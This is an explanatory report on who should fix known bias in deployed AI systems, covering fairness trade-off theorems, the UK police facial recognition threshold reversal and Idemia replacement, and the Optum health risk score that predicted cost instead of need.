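# Who Should Fix Known Bias in Deployed AI Systems, and by What Standard

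## What counts as bias, what counts as a repair, and who could make one

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to search for suspects, rank job applicants, pick out patients for extra care and decide which benefit claims to investigate. Tests have found that some of these systems treat groups differently. A system may, for example, make more mistakes about women than about men, or select members of one ethnic group less often than another. Many systems have stayed in use after such a finding, some with a repair and some without.

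One deployed AI system searches British police custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Their national council ordered a stricter setting, which reduced the gap, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, the journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025). A private company had written the software, the Home Office (the interior ministry) had commissioned the test, the police chiefs controlled the setting, and individual officers looked through the matches. Each could have reduced the harm in a different way. It is much less clear which of them had a duty to do so, or how small the gap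 had to be for the system to be acceptable.

### Terms

The developer of an AI model or system is the organisation that builds it. In European law, the developer is called a "provider", and a developer that sells its product is also a vendor. The deployer is the organisation, such as an employer, a hospital or a police force, that uses the system on people. One organisation can be both developer and deployer. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a policy document from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) as a "downstream developer" of the resulting model.

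A bias is known when someone has measured a difference in how a system treats groups and reported it to a person or body able to act on it. This definition applies whatever caused the difference. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three kinds of bias. Statistical bias arises when a sample does not represent the population. Systemic bias arises when an institution's ordinary rules favour some groups without anyone intending it. Human bias consists of errors of judgement by the people who build or use the system. The origin of a bias affects which repair will work. More training photographs can correct an unrepresentative sample, but more records from an institution that has always treated people unequally will mostly reproduce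 the inequality.

Remediation, or repair, is any step meant to remove or reduce a known bias or its harm. An output standard is a stated rule for which outputs, or which differences between groups, are acceptable. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the police software, used one in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It counts the system as equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant (chance could plausibly explain it), or if the variation makes no practical difference to people when police use the system. These conditions differ greatly in strictness. Almost any system will meet the significance condition if the test is small enough, so the laboratory wanted a group as large as the 401 people whose photographs it used. The condition about practical difference requires someone to judge which differences matter in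 practice.

### The repairs and who controls them

A threshold is the score above which a system flags, matches or selects someone. Moving it is the simplest repair, and most others need more money, access or authority.

| Repair | What it changes | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | How high a score must be before the system flags someone | The deployer, if the product lets it adjust the setting; otherwise the developer |
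| New training target or data | What the system learns to predict, or the examples it learns from | The developer, or a deployer that trains or fine-tunes the model itself |
| Replacement | The whole system | The deployer, or the body that buys systems on its behalf |
| Human review | What happens between the system's output and the decision | The deployer |
| Withdrawal | Whether the system stays in use, for some purposes or for all | The deployer for its own use; the developer for its customers; a court or regulator with power to order it |
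| Compensation | The position of people whom the system has already harmed | Whichever organisation accepts liability or loses in court |

A deployer can quickly change a threshold or reverse the change. Retraining a model takes longer, but the new model may reach all of the developer's customers at once. Compensation doesn't change the system, so it can only be part of an answer while the bias continues. Human review is attractive because it requires no change to the software, but its value depends on how well reviewers catch the system's errors. Reviewers may miss errors because people tend to trust automated systems either too much or too little, and Schwartz and colleagues warn against assuming that human control or awareness will remedy bias.

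People disagree about who should act first. In comments to NTIA, some respondents favoured placing responsibility on developers, who make the early design decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for focusing on the organisations that operate the systems, because they make the decisions that matter most for society. NTIA concluded that both must be accountable, each according to its role, and that developers should tell deployers about intended uses, while deployers should tell developers about refinements and actual effects. This exchange is especially important for repair, because a developer cannot retrain a model to remove a disparity it never hears about, and a deployer that has not seen test results by group has little basis for choosing a threshold.

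### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

Suppose a system flags people who it predicts will reoffend or who it predicts have a disease. The true cases are the people who actually go on to reoffend or actually have the disease. The true positive rate is the share of true cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Someone who wants the system to work equally well for everyone might naturally ask for all three to be equal across groups.

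Arithmetic usually rules that out. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out an identity that ties the rates together. If p is the share of true cases in a group, then

false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−precision)/precision × true positive rate

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are true cases, and the system flags pN × (true positive rate) of them. For each correct flag, there are (1−precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the total number of wrong flags by the (1−p)N people who are not true cases gives the formula.

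In a hypothetical case, a system assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B are true cases. The system's precision and true positive rate are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
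| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system flags the same share of true cases in each. But a person who should not be flagged is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

The best-known public argument about algorithmic bias was over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were accurate. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. With rates that far apart,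 a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

Someone who insists on equal false positive rates in the worked example therefore has to give something up. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80% would cut its true positive rate to 20%, so the system would miss 400 of the group's 500 true cases. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 20% would increase the number of people wrongly flagged in that group from 40 to 160 and reduce its precision to 50%, without making anyone in Group A better off. Making groups equal by worsening results for the better-off group without improving them for anyone is called levelling down.

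Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are true cases whichever group they belong to. The average score of true cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who are not true cases. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal shares of true cases or if prediction is perfect.

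Let p be a group's share of true cases, x the average score of its true cases, and y the average score of everyone else in the group. Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, so px + (1−p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1−x) × p/(1−p). The right-hand side changes with p unless x is 1, in which case y is 0. Groups with different shares of true cases can therefore have the same x and y only when every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

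Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet the conditions only when the data nearly fit one of the two exceptions, so settling for rough equality helps little. Replacing the algorithm with a person also helps little, because the theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

### What the theorems do not excuse

A developer might be tempted to answer any complaint about a disparity by citing these results. They support much less than that.

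They concern differences that follow from unequal shares of true cases, and the identity gives the expected size of such a difference. In the worked example, it accounts for false positive rates of 20% and 5%. If a test of the same system found a false positive rate of 40% in Group A, while Group B's precision and true positive rate were the same as in the example, then precision or the true positive rate must differ between the groups, and the developer would have to explain why.

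Some gaps in error rates between groups cannot be explained by the make-up of the database or by differences in the share of true cases. The National Physical Laboratory tested the police software against about 180,000 photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It measured false positives only on searches for people absent from the database. At one threshold, the software returned a false match in 5.5% of these searches for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

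The theorems also assume that the record of true cases is accurate. For tools like COMPAS, a reoffender is in practice someone the police arrest again. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's p is too high, and precision that looks equal across groups may not be, because it is calculated from the same faulty record.

Better prediction reduces the conflict even when it is imperfect. If precision and the true positive rate are both 95%, the false positive rates in the example become 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75. A trade-off at today's accuracy is therefore a poor reason to stop working on the system.

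The choice between measures is not a mathematical one. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one definition over another, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice should depend on what a flag does to people. If a flag brings a penalty, false positives do the damage. Chouldechova showed that, among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between groups in the average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the heavier and lighter penalties. If a flag meant a fine of £1,000 and no flag meant no fine, these people would pay £200 on average in Group A and £50 in Group B. If a flag brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the people who lose most are the true cases the system misses, so the true positive rate is the more natural measure to equalise.

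### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two concepts of discrimination, and they can call for conflicting repairs. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Schwartz and colleagues found in 2022 that courts and regulators had no uniform way of measuring either. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Federal hiring guidelines generally treated a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a claimant must also show that a statistically significant gap is large enough to matter in practice. If a flag in the worked example meant an invitation to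 interview, the system would select 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B, an impact ratio of 0.4, even though its precision and true positive rate are the same for both groups.

Now suppose a flag is a penalty again, and the deployer tries to close the gap in false positives by flagging people in Group A at a score of 70 or higher and people in Group B at 60 or higher. Two people who score 65 get different results only because of their group. The repair reduces the disparate impact on Group A, but it gives the person in Group B an argument that fits the definition of disparate treatment. Moving one threshold for everybody, or choosing a different training target after comparing results by group, carries less of this risk because group membership is used to test the system and not to make decisions about individuals. These methods may close less of the gap, though.

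A job applicant may do badly on an automated assessment because it was not designed for their disability, and may then have a claim to an adjustment under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Schwartz and colleagues point out that equal results for disabled and non-disabled people as groups do not settle such a claim.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome "the problem of many hands." Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (2014, first published in 1980) concerned government decisions, in which many officials take part. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, put the problem first among four barriers to accountability for computer systems.

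A classic case of harm with many causes is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom eventually died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists among the causes software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, any of which might have been harmless without the others. Machine learning involves even more people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which one group chooses the data, another chooses the type of model, and another picks the best version by a measure such as average accuracy, often starting from a general-purpose model that a different company trained. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose between versions.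 Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, so the number of people involved is not in itself an excuse.

Calling an organisation "responsible" for a harm can mean that it caused the harm, that it can prevent it, or that it is legally answerable for it. A developer that trained a hiring tool on unrepresentative data helped cause the disparity in its results. An employer that bought the tool did not, but it can stop using it immediately. The law may hold either or both liable, and liability need not depend on who caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues note that an actor may be answerable because it has the money to pay, because it can give an explanation, or because of its place in a hierarchy.

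When a bias is known, the ability to prevent harm deserves more weight than it usually gets. Philosophers commonly hold a person morally responsible only if the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known the consequences and was free to act otherwise. In most technological accidents, the condition in doubt is knowledge. But once someone has measured a bias and told a body that can act, that body can no longer plead ignorance. If it leaves the system running, it contributes to every further harm, regardless of who built the system. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, makes a similar argument about defective organisations: once the harmful effects are visible, people who have the knowledge and power to change the structure but don't may be responsible for what follows. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, which a vendor might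 offer by pointing to the bias in its competitors' products. If that excuse worked for one vendor, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible.

The harder cases are those Thompson describes, in which people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known of it, though they usually should have. He proposes naming overseers in advance, with the specific task of watching for structural faults and making or recommending changes, so that it is clear afterwards whom to blame for inaction. The overseers would have to be independent and well informed, and Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, because knowledge of an organisation comes largely from inside it. A developer's testing team has that knowledge but depends on the developer for its pay. An outside auditor is freer to report a bias but may need the developer's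 cooperation to find it.

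## British police face search: a known bias, a repair and its reversal

The Police National Database holds records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, and from Scotland, Northern Ireland and several national agencies. It launched in 2011 and added face search in 2013. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory test that exposed the bias, forces now run about 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain at a station.

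### How a search works

An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The software, made by the company Cognitec, compares the probe with the custody images and gives each comparison a similarity score. It returns a list of candidates who score above the threshold, best match first, up to a maximum number. A trained operator looks through the list, and if they think a candidate is the person in the probe, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office's rules treat a match as intelligence, never as evidence.

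A false match harms a stranger whose custody photograph resembles the probe image and who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image, whom the police still haven't identified. That stranger may have no criminal record. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. The National Physical Laboratory found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. So if the software makes more false matches on pictures of Black women, the people it wrongly brings under suspicion in those searches will mostly be other Black women.

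### What the laboratory measured

The laboratory's 401 volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, and police cadets under 18. Each had a custody-style photograph that could be added to a database of roughly 180,000 real custody images, used as filler. The laboratory searched the database using other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and smartphone photographs, as probes. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's custody-style photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

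With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database and every candidate is wrong. A threshold removes most of these wrong candidates, but also some right ones. In the table, "false matches" are the share of searches for people not in the database that returned anyone, and "correct matches" are the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right photograph in the first two places.

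| Group | False matches at 0.8 | Correct matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.9 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0% | 83.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the software then missed 13% of the Black subjects who were in the database, compared with 2% of the Asian subjects. A false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion, while a missed match leaves the police without a lead and may leave a crime unsolved.

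The average for Black subjects combines very different rates for women and men. A test that compared only ethnic groups, or only the sexes, would have missed how heavily the errors fall on Black women. Only 60 of the laboratory's volunteers were Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the 0.1% the laboratory measured for white women.

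It also tested three other settings, and they matter for judging the repair.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

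Wilding and Boffey reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That is the ratio at a threshold of 0.8, and at 0.7 it is only about five. But the lower threshold is much worse for Black women, because the software returns a false match in nearly three quarters of searches, compared with a tenth at 0.8. A stricter threshold can increase the ratio between two groups while reducing false matches for both and narrowing the gap between them. A standard for this software therefore has to specify whether it limits the ratio, the gap or the rate for the worst-off group.

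A setting of 0.85 appears to have offered the police a better compromise than either setting in the first table. In the test, it kept 97.4% of correct matches, with almost no difference between Black and white subjects (96.8% and 96.9%), and cut false matches for Black women to 1.2%. Results on real searches would be less favourable, because CCTV stills are usually poorer than the laboratory's photographs and the Police National Database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, which gives each probe image many more chances to resemble a stranger.

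Who appears on the candidate lists also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate in searches for people absent from the database, at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for men and women of each ethnic group, 37% of these wrong top candidates would be Black women and 4% would be white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches by arrest numbers instead, the shares became 9% and 29%. It concluded that the choice of probe images can affect the balance more than the algorithm's bias does. That is correct, but Black women are still overrepresented under the arrest weighting, with about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong top candidates. White men make up about 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong top candidates.

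### One set of results, several verdicts

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's companion test of a replacement algorithm, gives three conditions for an equitable system: no variation between groups, no statistically significant variation, or no variation that matters in practice. It joins them with "or", so a system needs to meet only one.

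The conditions give different results for the Cognitec software at different settings, and sometimes at the same setting. At a setting of 0.9 there are no false matches, so false matches meet the first condition. Correct matches fail the first and second conditions because the differences between the three ethnic groups are statistically significant. They may still meet the third, because the laboratory treats the people on the candidate list as the ones affected by errors, and a missed match puts nobody on the list.

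At a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate ranges from zero for white subjects to 0.6% for Black subjects, so it fails the first condition. It meets the second because the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant in a test of this size. A larger test of the same software might find the variation significant.

At 0.8, false matches fail the first two conditions, so the judgment depends on the third. The difference may have little practical effect if officers reliably reject the wrong candidates, but a large effect if they don't. The laboratory did not test human review, and it described the imbalance in the Cognitec results without giving an overall verdict. A police chief who called the system equitable at 0.8 and a critic who called it inequitable could both cite the same measurements.

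### A repair that lasted a month

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, while it was working to increase face searching significantly. It had already tested the search algorithm in 2022, after an upgrade. Wilding and Boffey reported that those earlier tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and performance that varied between racial groups.

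The minister Sarah Jones (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the laboratory had shared draft findings of bias with the Home Office in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. Home Office ministers first heard of the problem in October 2024, the same month the council reversed its order.

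The council reversed the change because searches were producing fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the council acknowledged that the change greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but recorded forces' complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

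The fall from 56% to 14% is a weaker argument than it looks, because it counts potential matches, not correct ones. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the candidates that disappeared were the wrong people, as the change intended. But if blurred CCTV images give genuine matches low scores, many of the lost candidates may have been real suspects. The police could find out how many correct matches the repair lost by sampling old searches and checking which candidates an investigation later confirmed.

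The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025, 21 months after seeing the draft findings. At the search rate the Home Office described, police ran about half a million searches in those 21 months. When it described the police response that day, the Home Office mentioned reissued training and guidance and updated equality assessments, but not the higher threshold or its reversal. Wilding and Boffey made both public the following week.

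The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only a week before publication, so it could not have questioned the reversal of the repair before then. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told" despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

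### Newer versions that the Home Office had not installed

A threshold changes how the police use a biased system but leaves the software unchanged. The version in the database, 5.5, dates from 2020, and by December 2025 its developer, Cognitec, was selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A Cognitec manager told the trade publication that several upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, including one that completely replaced the component that finds a face in a picture.

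Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology give some independent support to Cognitec's claim that its current product fixes the bias in its old one, a claim the company has a commercial interest in making. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5% with one from 2024. The 2024 algorithm is not the one in version 5.9, but Cognitec places its accuracy and bias between those of versions 5.5 and 5.9. An upgrade would therefore probably have helped, but these tests cannot show how large the remaining gap would have been on British custody images.

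The police in New South Wales, Australia, used a Cognitec algorithm from 2011 until 2025 without updating it. Biometric Update suggested that vendors or regulators might insist on contracts that limit how long a customer can use a version. Such a clause would have given Cognitec a way to act in the British case. Without one, Cognitec could improve its product, but the improvement had no effect on the people in the database until the Home Office chose to install it.

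### Does the defence hold?

The Home Office and the police have defended continued use on the grounds that two people check every match, the software finds nearly everyone who is in the database, and forces have reported no wrongful arrests.

Human review certainly reduces the harm, since the software never decides by itself whom to investigate, but it may not reduce the bias. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of wrong candidates in every group. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still produce a wrong candidate after review would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.005% for white women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would not change. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white women. Rejecting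 false matches is also hard because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on potential matches without enough checks, and that forces did not always record their use of the system, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of the findings by a company that sells face comparison software. They also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

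The second ground is that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. This figure measures how often the software misses a suspect, but the complaint was about it returning the wrong people. The laboratory also used good photographs, so the figure is little guide to how well the software works with poor ones. A Scottish review found that a sizeable portion of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* put the resulting match rate at 2%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because many of the people in Scottish probe images may not be in the database.

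The 99% figure is more useful as a clue to the threshold, which the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose to Wilding and Boffey. In the laboratory's test, the system found 97.4% of true matches at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and more at lower settings. A system that finds over 99% is therefore probably running at about 0.8 or below, where the test found a false match in at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database. The inspectorate's figures, as reported by CaraComp, are consistent with this. In the year to March 2026, 74% of the 291,341 retrospective searches returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the stricter setting, although the total may include searches of other databases. None of the official sources discussed here gives the threshold.

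By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but patchy records make forces less likely to recognise or report one. Arrest is also a narrow measure of harm. Wilding and Boffey noted that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, was never arrested after a live camera system misidentified him, but he says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. In January 2026, almost two years after the government received the draft findings, Jones told Parliament that the inspection would look at whether the bias had affected people.

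### Who had the duty, and who had the power

In an earlier answer, also titled *Police* (2025), Jones described the Home Office as the "provider" of the system and police forces as its "users". Jones said the laboratory test was meant to let forces assure themselves that they were meeting the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to equality in their work. According to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets a single threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

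This arrangement gave the duty and the power to fix the bias to the organisations that wanted the leads. People who are falsely matched had no representative in the decision, and the council could reverse it without outside approval. The Home Office learned of the bias first and controlled the choice of software, so it could have installed a newer version or insisted on a stricter threshold until a replacement was ready, but it treated the threshold as a matter for the police.

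The equality duty is a weak check on such a choice, because a body can give due regard to equality and still pick the less equal option, though not every choice is lawful. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that it would survive legal scrutiny. The police have a better argument if some of the lost leads would have identified people who would go on to commit serious crimes. They would then need to show how many such leads there were, and why an intermediate setting would not have kept most of them.

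No agreed error rate exists to settle the dispute. Jones told Parliament in another answer titled *Police* (2026) that the Home Office had set no acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by. The department also had not assessed the merits of a compensation scheme for people whom live systems wrongly identify.

### The replacement and the plans of November 2026

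The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, and the laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores run on a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found every person who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent. Because it made no errors, there were no differences between groups, and the laboratory judged the algorithm equitable in that range.

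Differences appeared at other settings. At a looser setting, where 5% of searches overall produced false matches, the false match rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over, but no difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant. At a much stricter setting, the software found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black subjects, and only 90.2% of Black women. Idemia's software is still an improvement on Cognitec's, which had large ethnic differences in false matches at an overall rate of 2.7%, while Idemia's had no significant ones at nearly twice that rate.

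The error-free range may be narrower in police work, or may not exist. The laboratory cautioned that scores shift with the quality of the probe image, so police may have to adjust the threshold. If genuine matches on poor CCTV images score below 3052, forces will again have a reason to ask for a lower setting. In its summary of 4 December 2025, the Home Office wrote that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". A spokesperson dropped the qualification the following week, telling Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". By November 2026, the Home Office was calling the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), again without mentioning settings.

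The Home Office had expected the replacement to be operational in 2026, but in November it announced that forces could roll out the software from 2027, nearly three years after the draft findings. The announcement gives no deadline for forces to stop using the Cognitec software.

The same announcement promised an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice that all forces must follow, and mandatory independent tests of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

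An outside body with such powers could address the failure to inform regulators and the council's freedom to reverse its own repair, if the law requires forces to report test results and threshold changes to it. Mandatory testing would add less, because the police chiefs already had the results of a careful independent test when they lowered the threshold, but they had no rule about what to do with them. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable and how national technical standards will emerge. The answers will have to come from the Police Reform Bill and the code of practice that is to follow. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November 2026.

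## The American health risk score that measured cost instead of need

American hospitals used a risk score to choose the patients who most needed extra care, but its developer had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. No single threshold could have fixed the score, whereas British police could reduce the bias in their face search by changing a threshold.

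The product, Impact Pro, came from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The scores help them choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

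### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines, procedures, costs, age and sex, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year, which was its label. A claims database has no column for need, so spending served as a substitute, which seems reasonable because sick people generally cost more than healthy ones.

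Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of treatment a year for patients in Group A, but only $2,400 in Group B, whose members find it harder to get to a doctor. A model forecasts these costs perfectly, and a hospital gives extra help to everyone with a forecast of $12,000 or more. A patient in Group A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in Group B needs five. Someone in Group B with four conditions gets no extra help, because the model correctly forecasts a cost of $9,600. This happens even if the model has no data on group membership, because last year's claims already reflect the lower spending.

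Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern when they compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

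The researchers tested the score for calibration, which here means that Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. The score roughly passes if the outcome is cost but fails if it is health. Two people can therefore agree to define fairness as calibration and still disagree about whether the score is fair, because the definition doesn't determine which outcome matters.

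More accurate prediction can ease the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision, but it would not have fixed this score. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked Black patients too low, because they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

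### How much a different target changed

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without the disparity. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

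That figure probably overstates what a new model could achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual chronic conditions, which a working model has to predict. The researchers also trained three models on the hospital's data, differing only in what they predicted. The next table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest and gives their share of the cost and illness in the whole test population. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

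| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model identified fewer of the most expensive patients, but almost as much of the avoidable cost. This weakens the best argument for predicting total cost, which is that the programmes exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on things like primary care. A hospital that wants to save money this way has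 more reason to predict avoidable costs than total costs.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. But the evidence of bias also includes laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which were worse for Black patients at the same score, with signs of more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

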